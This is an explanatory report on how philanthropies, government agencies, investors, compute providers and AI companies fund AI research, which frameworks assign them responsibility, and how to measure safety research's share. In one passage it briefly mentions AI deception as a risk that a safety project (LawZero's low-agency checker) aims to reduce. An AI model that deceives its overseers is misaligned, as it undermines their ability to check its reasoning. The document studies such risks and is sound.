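# What funders and compute providers owe for the direction of AI research

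## Who pays for AI research, and what each payer can decide

Artificial intelligence (AI) research requires money for salaries and for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Philanthropies, government agencies, venture funds and large technology companies pay for much of this research. AI companies also fund research from customer revenue. A funder is anyone who pays for AI research through grants, share purchases, loans or contracts. A compute provider is a company or public body that sells, rents or gives access to compute. The best-known are cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out machines in their data centres.

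These payers decide separately. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 22,364 AI-related grants made by US federal agencies alone between 2013 and 2024. Each agency made its grants for its own purposes. No single body sets the agenda for AI research, so nobody has chosen its safety profile, meaning the amount and kind of safety research within AI research as a whole. Every payer has legal duties, but they are mostly owed to donors, taxpayers, shareholders or customers, and they concern the payer's own money. They largely do not cover how the whole field divides its effort.

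### Safety research and capabilities research

Safety research is work meant to find, measure, prevent or contain harm from AI systems. Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply.

A project at LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is a fairly clear case of safety research. LawZero is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, hoping to reduce the risk of deception. The project appears in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a 2026 announcement by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The institute uses "alignment research"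 to mean research on how to build AI that follows human intent and stays under human control.

Making a trained model respond faster is one example of capabilities research. One company told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection regulator, that it wanted senior staff to work with a partner company on this problem and on new model architectures. The statement is in one of the documents on which the FTC based *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

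Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions present optimisers will reach. Their method follows a known probability distribution, so developers might be able to anticipate the result and steer towards safer models. That is a safety aim, and the AI Security Institute funds the work as alignment research. But the project will also test whether a change to the model's architecture makes training faster and improves performance. Someone who sorts research by its stated purpose will therefore count the whole grant as safety, but may count only half of it, or none, if they sort by likely effect.

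### Five forms of leverage

Leverage is a funder's power to change what a recipient does by offering, conditioning or withdrawing support. It comes in five forms.

- Selecting: the funder chooses which people, projects or companies to support, and may publish in advance the topics it wants.
- Setting conditions: the funder attaches a funding condition, a requirement that the recipient must meet to receive or keep money or compute.
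- Voice or vote: the funder has a right to speak before the recipient decides something, or to vote on the decision or on the directors who take it.
- Receiving information: the funder sees accounts, results or plans that outsiders do not.
- Withdrawing: the funder stops paying, declines to renew, or sells its stake.

A condition is little more than a request unless the funder can find out whether the recipient has met it and can act if the recipient has not. For this reason, some funders pay in tranches, which are instalments released only when the recipient has met an agreed condition.

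### Philanthropies

Philanthropies fund research mainly through grants, which are payments for a stated purpose that the recipient does not repay and that give the donor no share in any profit. They often issue a call for proposals first. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from 2025, listed the research areas that the foundation and its technical advisers thought most useful. The foundation expected to spend about $40 million on them in five months. In its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offered one- to three-year grants in two sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to $5 million or more.

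A foundation can initiate projects before anyone applies, as well as choose among other people's ideas. Some grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mentor participants in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* lists the grantmaking tasks that these participants take on. They assess in writing how important, neglected and tractable a possible project is, pitch neglected work to people who might do it, and process unsolicited proposals.

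In the United States, the tax authority and the state attorneys general police how the money is used. A private foundation owes an excise tax if it makes a grant to an organisation that is not a public charity (with a few exceptions) and fails to exercise "expenditure responsibility". Expenditure responsibility requires the foundation to make all reasonable efforts to see that the recipient spends the grant solely on its purpose, to get full reports from the recipient, and to report to the IRS, according to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*. The IRS's *Grants by private foundations* adds that the foundation may also have to make inquiries before the grant and act on violations after it. The California Attorney General regulates charities to protect charitable assets for their intended use, and most other states give their attorney general a similar role in enforcing charity registration, according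 to *Charities Regulation 101*, a guide from the attorneys general's national association, NAAG.

These rules all concern whether a foundation spent its money as it said it would. A foundation that funded only faster chips could satisfy them if it did so openly, kept good records, and had a purpose that counted as charitable.

### Government agencies

Agencies use grants too, which mostly leave the design of the project to the researcher. They also use contracts, which buy work that the agency has specified. US agencies have a third option, the other transaction agreement, which is exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules. Stanford HAI found that grants made up $15.9 billion of about $20.5 billion in US public spending on AI between 2013 and 2024. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Health and Human Services each supplied roughly 40 percent of the grant money in 2024.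 The Department of Defense supplied about three-quarters of the money for contracts and other transaction agreements. How much freedom a researcher keeps therefore depends partly on which agency pays.

The UK institute's 2026 round shows how much selection an agency does. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. They then worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets, altering many of the proposals, including some that the funder later rejected. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose the final 60.

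An agency answers to the legislature that votes its budget, usually through a minister or agency head, and to the courts if it exceeds its legal powers. In principle, citizens can hold it to account for its research portfolio, which they cannot do with a private donor. But that portfolio is small compared with US private investment in AI, which was $285.9 billion in 2025, though that figure covers far more than research.

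### Venture and corporate investors

A venture fund pools other people's money and buys shares in young companies. It chooses which companies to fund but has only limited control over which research they do. Shares usually let the fund vote for directors, and a fund that leads an investment often negotiates a board seat and the right to see the accounts. Some investors instead use a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares at an agreed event, such as the next sale of shares. Until then, the investor normally has no vote. Such notes can be very large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes an $80 billion accounting loss at the AI company Anthropic to notes whose value rose with the company's share price.

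Investors have less power than foundations to withdraw their funding. A foundation can hold back next year's instalment, but once an investor has bought newly issued shares, the money belongs to the company. The investor can stay out of the next round or sell its shares to someone else, though a sale does not change the research budget. If the investor is a fund, its managers are legally accountable to the people whose money they invest, chiefly for looking after it and seeking a return.

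Corporate investors tend to want more than a return. The FTC compelled companies to provide information about three partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, and studied their terms as of September 2024. At least one cloud company had a right to consult with its partner's leadership, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which let it attend meetings without voting, but gave it up in 2024. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. These investors could therefore give their views but mostly could not vote. They also received a lot of information. For example, one cloud company could see its partner's weekly revenue trends.

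The conditions that FTC staff describe are commercial. One partnership effectively barred the developer from releasing a model on its own before it was available on the partner's cloud. The FTC redacted many passages, so there could be a safety condition that the public cannot see. The published terms do show that investors of this size can obtain detailed conditions when they want them. The investing companies answer to their own shareholders and to competition regulators.

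### Public benefit corporations

Directors of an ordinary US company run it, broadly speaking, for its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are instead public benefit corporations under Delaware law. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of such companies to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's founding certificate.

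Directors satisfy this duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. They owe no duty to the members of the public whom the purpose is supposed to benefit. Only stockholders can sue, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a company worth $1 trillion, 2 percent of the shares is worth $20 billion, so a listing would let many more investors sue. The company must also give stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose, including objectives, standards and facts. It has to publish the statement only if its certificate or bylaws require it.

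Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a trust of financially disinterested people that can elect a majority of the directors. The founders' company will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The shares held mainly by business partners have no vote except where the law requires one. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Whether or not they can, a new investor who buys ordinary shares gets very little say over research.

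### Compute providers

A cloud company can influence research through compute contracts, under which customers rent processing power for a set period at an agreed price. It can also give free credits that recipients can spend only on its own machines. A chip company sells its hardware, so after the sale it can withhold little beyond support and future orders.

The contract lets the provider choose its customers, set terms of use, see how much the customer consumes, and suspend or decline to renew the service, but it gives the provider no vote. Many providers are also investors, and the two roles are linked by what the FTC calls circular spending, in which the cloud company invests in an AI developer and the developer commits to spend a large part of the money on that company's cloud. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to public reports, and Anthropic had committed to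 spend at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company noted internally that it ran little risk, since it could resell the machines or use them itself if the developer failed. A provider in that position could perhaps afford to refuse a customer, though it would still lose the revenue.

A compute provider owes its customers what their contracts promise, and it answers to its shareholders and to regulators. If a contract doesn't mention safety, the provider has no obvious right to cut a customer off over research priorities.

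### AI companies' own revenue

An AI company that pays for research from sales has all five forms of leverage over its own laboratories. Its managers, who answer to the board, pick the projects, allocate the compute, read the results and cancel projects they dislike. Outside funders' importance to such a company depends on whether its sales cover its costs.

OpenAI's revenue does not cover its spending, and investors pay the difference. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent $8.6 billion on research alone and took in $5.7 billion in revenue, according to a Chinese-language report based on figures OpenAI gave its shareholders (龙, 2026, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*). In 2025, it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash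 burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, which makes it harder for any one investor to threaten the company. But it is tied to its suppliers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports from the same filing that Anthropic has $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases.

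### The payers compared

The table gives the usual position for each payer. Individual agreements vary a great deal, above all for investors.

| Payer | Selecting | Setting conditions | Voice or vote | Receiving information | Withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Strong; can propose projects itself | Grant agreement | Rare | Progress and spending reports | Holds back a tranche or declines renewal |
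| Government agency | Strong; calls and expert review | Award terms and public law | Rare for grants; contracts specify the work | Reports and audits | Ends or declines to renew the award |
| Venture investor | Companies, seldom projects | Negotiated at purchase | Usually a vote, sometimes a board seat | Accounts, by agreement | Skips the next round or sells |
| Corporate investor | Companies, seldom projects | Cloud spending, exclusivity, product access | Often consultation without a vote | Financial and technical data | Skips the next round or sells |
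| Compute provider | Customers and recipients of credits | Terms of use | None from the contract alone | Orders, payments, level of use | Suspends or declines to renew |
| AI company, from revenue | Every internal project | Internal policy | Managers and board decide | Nearly complete | Cancels the project |

One organisation can appear in several rows. The UK institute's funding programme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in credits from Amazon's cloud business, and venture capital from private funders (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Anthropic backed it from the start. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Amazon therefore gives compute to safety researchers, rents it to Anthropic, and owns part of Anthropic. It could keep every promise it made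 to the safety researchers without doing anything about the research that its much larger investment in Anthropic pays for.

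## How to decide which funders are answerable

Amazon's contracts settle what it owes to Anthropic and to the safety researchers who use its credits, but not whether it is also answerable for what Anthropic does with Amazon's money and computers. A funder is answerable for an outcome if it owes other people a justification for its role, and if they may fairly criticise it or demand a change when that justification is poor. Philosophers and lawyers developed the tests for answerability for other cases, such as oil spills, bombing raids and clothing factories.

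Before applying any test, one has to specify what the funder might be answerable for. The political theorist Dennis Thompson points out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that after the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, it was hard to name anyone who caused "the environmental harm" as a whole, but easier to find people who had failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, if an AI developer releases a model without testing it for a known danger, one can trace that outcome to particular people and their backers, but it is much harder to trace a field-wide shortage of safety research to anyone.

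### Many hands

So many people contribute to a large undertaking in so many ways that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. It is unfair to blame individuals who could not have prevented the harm, but blaming only the organisation condemns or excuses all its members equally, whatever each did.

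Thompson's solution is to keep assessing each participant's responsibility individually. He holds people responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions were among its causes and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He was writing about officials inside organisations. Funders are separate organisations with no common superior, which if anything makes the problem harder, but his criteria do not require participants to belong to the same hierarchy.

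Even a small contribution can make someone one of the causes of a disaster. Calling them an important cause requires a further judgment, often about whether they failed to do something that others were entitled to expect of them. An oil executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the crew on the rig and still deserve to be named if he neglected his duty. By the same reasoning, an investor with a board seat who never read the safety reports could be an important cause of a bad release, even if the engineers contributed more.

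Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who should have known that crews were likely to skip procedures, for example because everyone had strong incentives to finish quickly, does not have that excuse, even if he did not foresee which crew would skip which procedure. Similarly, a funder that pays extra for an early release can hardly claim to be surprised when the developer cuts its testing short.

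Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked the alternatives. Thompson allows that US regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but the regulators had the authority to require more spending on safety to match the risk. An agency or investor that feels obliged to back AI for economic reasons is in much the same position.

### When no single funder makes a difference

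Suppose that ten funders each give $10 million to an AI project that needs $80 million. The project later does serious harm of a kind that all ten could have foreseen. If one or two funders had withdrawn, the project would still have had enough money to go ahead. A third withdrawal would have stopped it.

Each of the ten funders can therefore say truthfully that the project would have happened without its money, even though together they paid for all of it. Thompson points out that if we excuse each person because the others would have been enough, nobody is responsible.

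He therefore adopts a revised test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A contribution counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had there been no surplus of other sufficient causes. If we set aside any two funders in the example, the remaining eight supply exactly $80 million, so the project needs every one of them. Since the two we set aside could be any of the ten, all ten funders pass the test.

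Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. For Parfit, the people who do the harm together are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. This excludes bystanders, such as a foundation that gave nothing, because three donors could have stopped the project without its help.

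Any three of the ten funders could have stopped the project, so there are 120 smallest groups that could have done so, and each funder belongs to 36 of them. Parfit's definition gives no basis for choosing between these groups. Since the funders are in identical positions, it seems most reasonable to say that all ten did the harm together.

If one funder's withdrawal would change nothing, a person who cares only about consequences may see no good in it, even if three funders together could stop the project. That excuse is only as good as the funder's grounds for confidence about what the others will do, and funders seldom know this for certain. Suppose each of the other nine has an independent 10 percent chance of withdrawing. The probability that exactly two of them withdraw is 36 × 0.1² × 0.9⁷, or about 17 percent, and in that case the tenth funder's decision settles whether the project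 happens. That is a large effect for a tenth of the money. If each of the others has only a 1 percent chance of withdrawing, the probability drops to about 0.3 percent.

Replaceability is the degree to which others would supply the same support if one funder withdrew. If two more funders were each ready to put in $10 million, five of the original ten would have to leave before the project stopped, so one funder's withdrawal would do almost nothing to prevent it. A funder might do more good by staying and asking for safety tests. This is a reasonable argument about what to do next, but it doesn't excuse a funder that stays and asks for nothing.

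By the same numbers, three funders that agree on a safety condition can make the whole project depend on it if there are no replacements, but five must agree if two replacements are waiting. The usual worry is that such agreements might breach competition law. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises in its 2026 guidance on responsible AI that credible joint efforts do not usually do so, though companies should be open about them and may need to consult the authorities.

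Philosophers disagree about how often nobody is responsible for a joint outcome. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that others have been too quick to find such cases. In a later paper, they distinguish a "responsibility void", where no participant is responsible, from "fragmented" responsibility, where different participants are responsible for different features of the outcome. AI funding looks more like the fragmented kind. One investor may have pressed for the early release date, while another may have known about the missing tests and kept quiet.

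### Complicity, and the view that only the developer is responsible

Many people would say that the developer alone is responsible, since the developer decides what to build and release. On this view, the funder only supplied money, which is useful for almost anything, and someone else freely made the decision that led to the harm. They would compare the funder to an electricity company, which isn't blamed when a customer uses its power to plan a burglary.

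The literature on complicity covers when a supplier or helper is answerable for what others do, as an electricity company normally is not. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crewman made a noticeable difference. Kutz holds each crewman accountable for what they did together, however little difference he made, because each intended to do his part. On this view, a funder that joins a consortium to build a system is accountable for what the consortium does, even if the other members had already raised enough money.

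Kutz's theory is much less useful for judging people who take part without meaning to. Someone whose pension is in an index fund, which buys shares in every large company, does not intend to help build any particular AI system. A supplier that knows what its customer is doing but only wants to be paid is a borderline case.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). In their account, an accomplice's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how knowingly and freely the accomplice acted, and how much the act contributed. They multiply these factors, so the product is zero if any factor is zero, and then add blame if the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A contribution counts if it could have been decisive, even if it was not.

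They also think that complicity is sometimes justified. One of their main cases is the aid agencies that, after the Rwandan genocide, fed refugees in camps the killers controlled. The agencies helped the killers, but it may still have been right to stay. A funder could defend its support for a careless developer in the same way if staying let it improve the developer's testing, but it would need to show that the testing did improve.

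The electricity company is blameless because it supplies everyone on the same terms and had no way of knowing about the burglary. A foundation that chose a project from many proposals cannot make that defence. The developer's guilt does not absolve the foundation either, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. The objection does succeed against the view that funders are as responsible as developers. On Lepora and Goodin's account, most funders would be much less responsible.

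### What the United Nations expects of banks and investors

The most detailed practical guidance on funders comes from the United Nations. Its 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights distinguish companies that cause a harm, companies that contribute to it, and companies whose operations, products or services are directly linked to it through a business relationship. The Principles create no legal liability. In 2017 OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, explained how they apply to banks. The table pairs OHCHR's examples with invented AI parallels.

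| Involvement | OHCHR's example | A parallel in AI | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | A bank discriminates in its own hiring | An AI company harms people with a model it built from its own revenue | Stop the harm and remedy it |
| Contributes to it | A bank finances a project with a clear risk of forced displacement and does not press the client to reduce the risk | An investor knows that a developer has no plan to test for a dangerous capability and does not ask for one | Stop contributing, use its leverage over the rest, and help with the remedy |
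| Is directly linked to it | A client breaks agreed safety rules and endangers its workers | A developer breaks testing commitments that its investor had obtained and checked | Use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm |

A bank can contribute to harm by giving its client an incentive to cause it, for instance by recommending cost cuts that make nearby communities much more likely to lose their livelihoods. It can also contribute by doing nothing about a risk it knew or should have known about. A bank that is at first only linked to a harm can come to contribute to it if it learns that the harm is continuing and fails, over time, to take reasonable steps. Those steps include raising the matter with the client's board, persuading other banks to join in, and making further finance depend on a correction.

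OHCHR judges contribution by the bank's own conduct, so a bank that takes reasonable precautions has not contributed even if the client later does harm. Thompson would describe the same bank as a cause with a good excuse. The difference here is mostly a matter of wording, but it has practical effects in other cases because, under the Principles, only companies that caused or contributed to a harm have to help remedy it.

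OHCHR also says that a bank without leverage still has responsibility. A lack of leverage limits what the bank can do, but the bank is still involved. It should try to gain leverage, perhaps by joining with other banks. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after asking whether leaving would itself hurt people.

The guidance covers even institutions with a distant connection to a company. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Investors, environmental, social and governance approaches and human rights* (2024) covers institutional investors, including venture capital funds and endowments. It calls for closer examination by an investor in a private company than by a large passive index fund. Even a bank that only holds shares for a client has a business relationship with the company, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Human Rights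 Office confirms banks have human rights responsibilities*.

The OECD applies the same scheme to AI. Its voluntary guidance counts venture capital firms, cloud companies, other compute providers and chip makers among the "suppliers of AI inputs" who should look for harms they may cause, contribute to or be linked to. The guidance deliberately does not rank the risks. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, criticises the final text in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* for failing to identify AI's risks to people and the environment. So a funder that follows the guidance must decide for itself which harms it ought to foresee, and funders disagree about that.

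Some critics hold that only governments should set limits on AI research. Governments have a mandate from voters and can bind every competitor at once, while a cautious funder loses business to a less cautious one. This objection is serious, especially for the largest funders and compute providers. If the few biggest cloud companies agreed to refuse a line of research, their decision would work much like a law that nobody had voted for.

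But a funder that declines to pay for something dangerous is only deciding how to spend its own money. The Guiding Principles hold companies responsible whether or not governments do their part, with good reason, since governments often don't. The objection is better taken as an argument about how funders should act, which favours those that set conditions on their own support, publish them and accept public rules when these arrive.

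### Responsibility without blame

All these tests are for wrongs that a funder helped to bring about. They don't help much with the field's safety profile, because nobody chose it. The philosopher Iris Marion Young considers a problem of this kind in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), where she asks who is responsible for conditions in sweatshops. The US retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and many of those suppliers used subcontractors. Factory owners said that they would go out of business if they paid more, and poor countries' governments said that they would lose investment if they enforced their labour laws.

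Young contrasts a "liability model", used to find who is at fault for a harm, with her own "social connection model". Under the connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change those processes, even if nobody can trace a particular result to their actions. This responsibility is mainly for the future and carries no blame, and people can meet it only by acting with others. They must also question normal practice, which the liability model uses as the baseline for judging fault. Young still applies the liability model to factory managers who break the law.

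AI funding has some of the same structure. A pension fund invests in a venture fund, which invests in a developer, which rents machines from a cloud company, which buys chips. People at each stage can say that a competitor would overtake them if they slowed down for safety. Funding a developer as a reward for more capable models is normal and breaks no rule.

But Young's model applies only if a shortage of safety research is an injustice in her sense. She reserves the term for arrangements that put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities. Someone who thinks advanced AI endangers the public, who had no say in the matter, could argue that the shortage qualifies, while those who think the dangers are small will see an ordinary disagreement about research priorities.

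Young also does not work out how much anyone must do. She says that people with more power over the process have more responsibility, and admits that nobody can work on every injustice they are connected to. A funder could accept her argument and still not know whether it owes safety research a thousand dollars or half its budget.

### Avoiding harm and paying for safety

A duty not to enable harm applies to each funder separately. If a foundation's grant would support a reckless project, the foundation should attach conditions or refuse to fund it, no matter how many other funders behave well. A duty to pay for safety research is different, because it is usually unclear who has failed when the research does not happen.

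The ten funders are another example. Suppose each could give $10 million to a safety programme that needs $80 million. The programme then needs gifts from any eight of them. Parfit's argument covers benefits as well as harms, so a funder may have reason to give because its gift is part of a set that together helps people. Still, if only five give, it is hard to say which of the others did wrong. At most, each funder has a general duty to support good causes, with wide freedom to choose among them.

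This general duty falls on a particular funder only when there is a further reason to hold that funder responsible. The reason can be a promise, as when a company raises money on the strength of a stated safety mission, or a public mandate like that of the UK's AI Security Institute. It can also be the funder's part in creating the risk. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that contributes to a harm must use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm, and an investor in a dangerous system could plausibly do so by getting the developer to pay for research on making it safe. Finally, a funder may be the only one able to help, for example if a study needs more compute than any university has.

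OHCHR points out that if the one willing company pays for an entire remedy, the others have an incentive to deny responsibility. Philanthropies may create the same incentive when they pay for safety research that developers and their investors ought to fund. That is a reason to ask developers and investors to contribute, but hardly to let the research go undone.

A funder's duty to avoid harm and its duty to support safety research cannot replace each other. The Guiding Principles state that a company's support for human rights does not offset its failure to respect them elsewhere. An investor whose portfolio causes no harm may still have done nothing for safety research.

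Thompson suggests that when the harm is larger than the sum of everyone's faults, the participants should appoint named people to watch over the structure and propose changes, and hold them to account if they fail, instead of dividing up the blame. These overseers must be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best tend to have friends in it. AI funders could share the cost of an overseer for the whole field, which would at least make it clear whom to hold to account.

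Academics may worry that this invites funders to interfere. Researchers often see promising questions that their funders do not, and a funder may be wrong about what is safe. They are right to worry when a funder controls methods, conclusions or publication. They have less reason to worry when the funder only chooses topics, because a funder with limited money has to choose somehow, and no researcher has a right to a particular funder's support. Even then, a field that depends on a few like-minded funders will become narrower, so the reasons for funding more safety research also support having many kinds of funder.

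Funders can bring safety into research in lighter ways. The Kavli Foundation, which supports basic science, leaves scientists to pursue their own questions, but has set up centres at Berkeley and Cambridge where scientists discuss the ethics of discoveries with the public long before anyone applies them. Smith explains in *Funding for AI and Other Discoveries* that the public has usually become involved only once a technology is in use or controversial.

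### The questions in order

These theories can be combined into a procedure for judging a particular funder. The first step is to name the outcome as narrowly as the facts allow.

1. Did the funder contribute? Its support counts if it was part of what made the project possible, even if others gave more than enough. If it did not contribute, it is not to blame for the harm, though Young might still ask it to help change the system.
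2. Could it foresee the harm? It must have known, or been in a position where it should have known, that harm of this kind was likely. If it could not, it is excused for the past. It must act once it finds out.
3. Did it have leverage? A funder that could have obtained a change, alone or with others, should have tried. One that could not should have looked for allies or considered leaving.
4. Did it profit? Profit doesn't make a funder responsible by itself. The Guiding Principles note that people may see a company as complicit if it benefits from an abuse, but that is a remark about perceptions. Profit matters mainly because a funder that gained from the risk has a weaker claim that others should pay to reduce it.
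5. Could it act at reasonable cost? The worse and the more likely the harm, the more cost a funder should accept. A small fund need not bankrupt itself to prevent a minor harm.

The order matters because contribution and foresight determine whether a funder is at fault at all, while leverage, profit and cost determine how much we can ask of it. Starting with profit tends to lead critics to accuse whoever is richest, and funders that start with leverage tend to excuse themselves too early.

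For compute providers, *From Compute to Coercion* proposes a similar scale. Governments would base each provider's legal duties on the severity and likelihood of the harm, and on the provider's knowledge, control, available means and leverage over the customer. The list omits profit, which is defensible in a scheme for preventing harm, since profit matters more when somebody has to pay for a remedy.

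### The procedure applied to four kinds of payer

Imagine a developer about to release a model after very little safety testing, despite signs that it could help people carry out serious attacks.

A philanthropy that gave a grant for this work contributed to it, and probably read the plan in a proposal. It has leverage if part of the grant is still unpaid. It makes no profit, but it can easily redirect its money, so it has few excuses. Kutz would hold it accountable because it chose to take part in the project, and Lepora and Goodin would ask how much its grant contributed. The UN scheme fits less well because the Guiding Principles are for businesses. It does cover endowment funds as investors, so UN guidance could apply more clearly to the shares a foundation owns than to the grants it makes.

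A government agency is in a similar position as a funder and usually has better access to expert advice, but it may find it politically difficult to refuse funding, as when ministers want a national AI industry. Thompson would want to know which officials approved the award and what they could have insisted on. The UN approach starts instead from the state's duty to protect human rights, which the Working Group extends to the state's role as an economic actor. Agencies are also the funders most clearly bound to fund safety research, if their mandate includes it. In their case, the view that limits on research are a matter for government supports the duty.

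The theories disagree most about investors. A venture fund that led the last sale of shares supplied new money, had a chance to ask questions and expects to profit, so it is answerable on every account. A fund that bought its shares from another investor gave the developer no money. Under Thompson's causal test, it may not be answerable for the purchase, but it is answerable for how it votes afterwards. Kutz would probably excuse a passive index fund. Under the UN guidance, the same fund has a business relationship with the developer and should use whatever leverage it has. For Young, it matters that such funds are powerful together even if each is weak alone. Duties to clients may make it harder for an investor to act, and so may the law. By April 2024, the Working Group counted 24 US states with rules against the use of environmental, social and governance criteria in investing.

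A developer cannot do without computing power, but it might be able to get it from another provider, depending on how scarce the machines are. A compute provider profits from the sale and can suspend the service if its contract allows. Its best excuse is ignorance, since it may see how much computing a customer does without knowing the purpose. The case for giving providers specific duties depends largely on how far that excuse holds. Kutz's theory is lenient towards a provider that sells the same service to everyone, but the OECD still expects such a provider to look for the risks. A cloud company that also owns shares in the developer has weaker excuses than a company in either role alone, because it may learn about the missing tests as an investor and be able to stop the work that day as a supplier.

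## How to measure the share of money and compute that goes to safety

A duty to pay for more safety research makes sense only if there is too little of it now. Safety's share of the total ranges from about 0.2 percent to more than 8 percent, depending on what one counts. To measure it, one has to define safety research, choose a unit such as papers, dollars, staff or compute, choose a total to divide by, and avoid counting anything twice.

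### What counts as safety research

There is no agreed definition of AI safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University had to write its own because the field has no authoritative journal and the leading research repositories have no single category for it. ETO chose a very broad definition and trained a machine-learning model to find articles that fit. A narrower definition covers only the dangers of the most advanced models and treats fairness, reliability and truthfulness as separate categories. Someone whose main worry is a medical system that gives wrong answers would find that definition much too narrow.

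A project's label can also be misleading. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, is named after the practice of presenting capabilities research as safety research. They combined many language models' results on ordinary capability tests into one capability score per model, then checked how closely results on each safety test followed that score. Several popular safety tests followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore do better on such a test by training a more capable model, and a funder that paid for the improvement as safety research might have got it anyway. Other safety scores did not rise with capability, and more capable models did worse on a test that penalises knowledge useful for making weapons.

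Those models are now old, so the individual results may have changed. But the same difficulty affects whole lines of research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began largely as safety research and is now a standard way to make a commercial chatbot useful. A keyword search for RLHF and related methods finds 25 preprints from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Anyone who counts them all as safety research will mistake some ordinary product development for growth in safety research.

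If funders or regulators reward a high safety share, the easiest way for a company to get one is to relabel some of its capabilities research as safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a strict rule to prevent this: any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The rule would exclude most RLHF from the safety share, and probably also the Stanford project on optimisers that the UK's AI Security Institute funds as alignment research. It works well against relabelling but undercounts safety effort, since some useful safety research also makes models better. It seems best to publish two shares, one by stated purpose and one by the strict rule, and to treat the difference as disputed.

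### Papers

Papers are the easiest unit to count because they are public. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety-related articles appeared from 2018 to 2023, about 2 percent of all AI research. Safety output grew by 312 percent over the period, but AI research as a whole grew too. ETO includes only articles with English titles and abstracts, so it misses work published only in Chinese.

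At the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the share of accepted papers that meet the narrower definition of safety rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 1.5 percent in 2023 and 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. Over the whole period, 2,328 of 55,794 accepted papers, or 4.2 percent, met that definition. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so many borderline papers could have been classified differently.

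The narrower definition gives the larger share mostly because the years differ. From 2019 to 2023, the conferences accepted 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or 0.9 percent, which is about half of ETO's share for nearly the same period.

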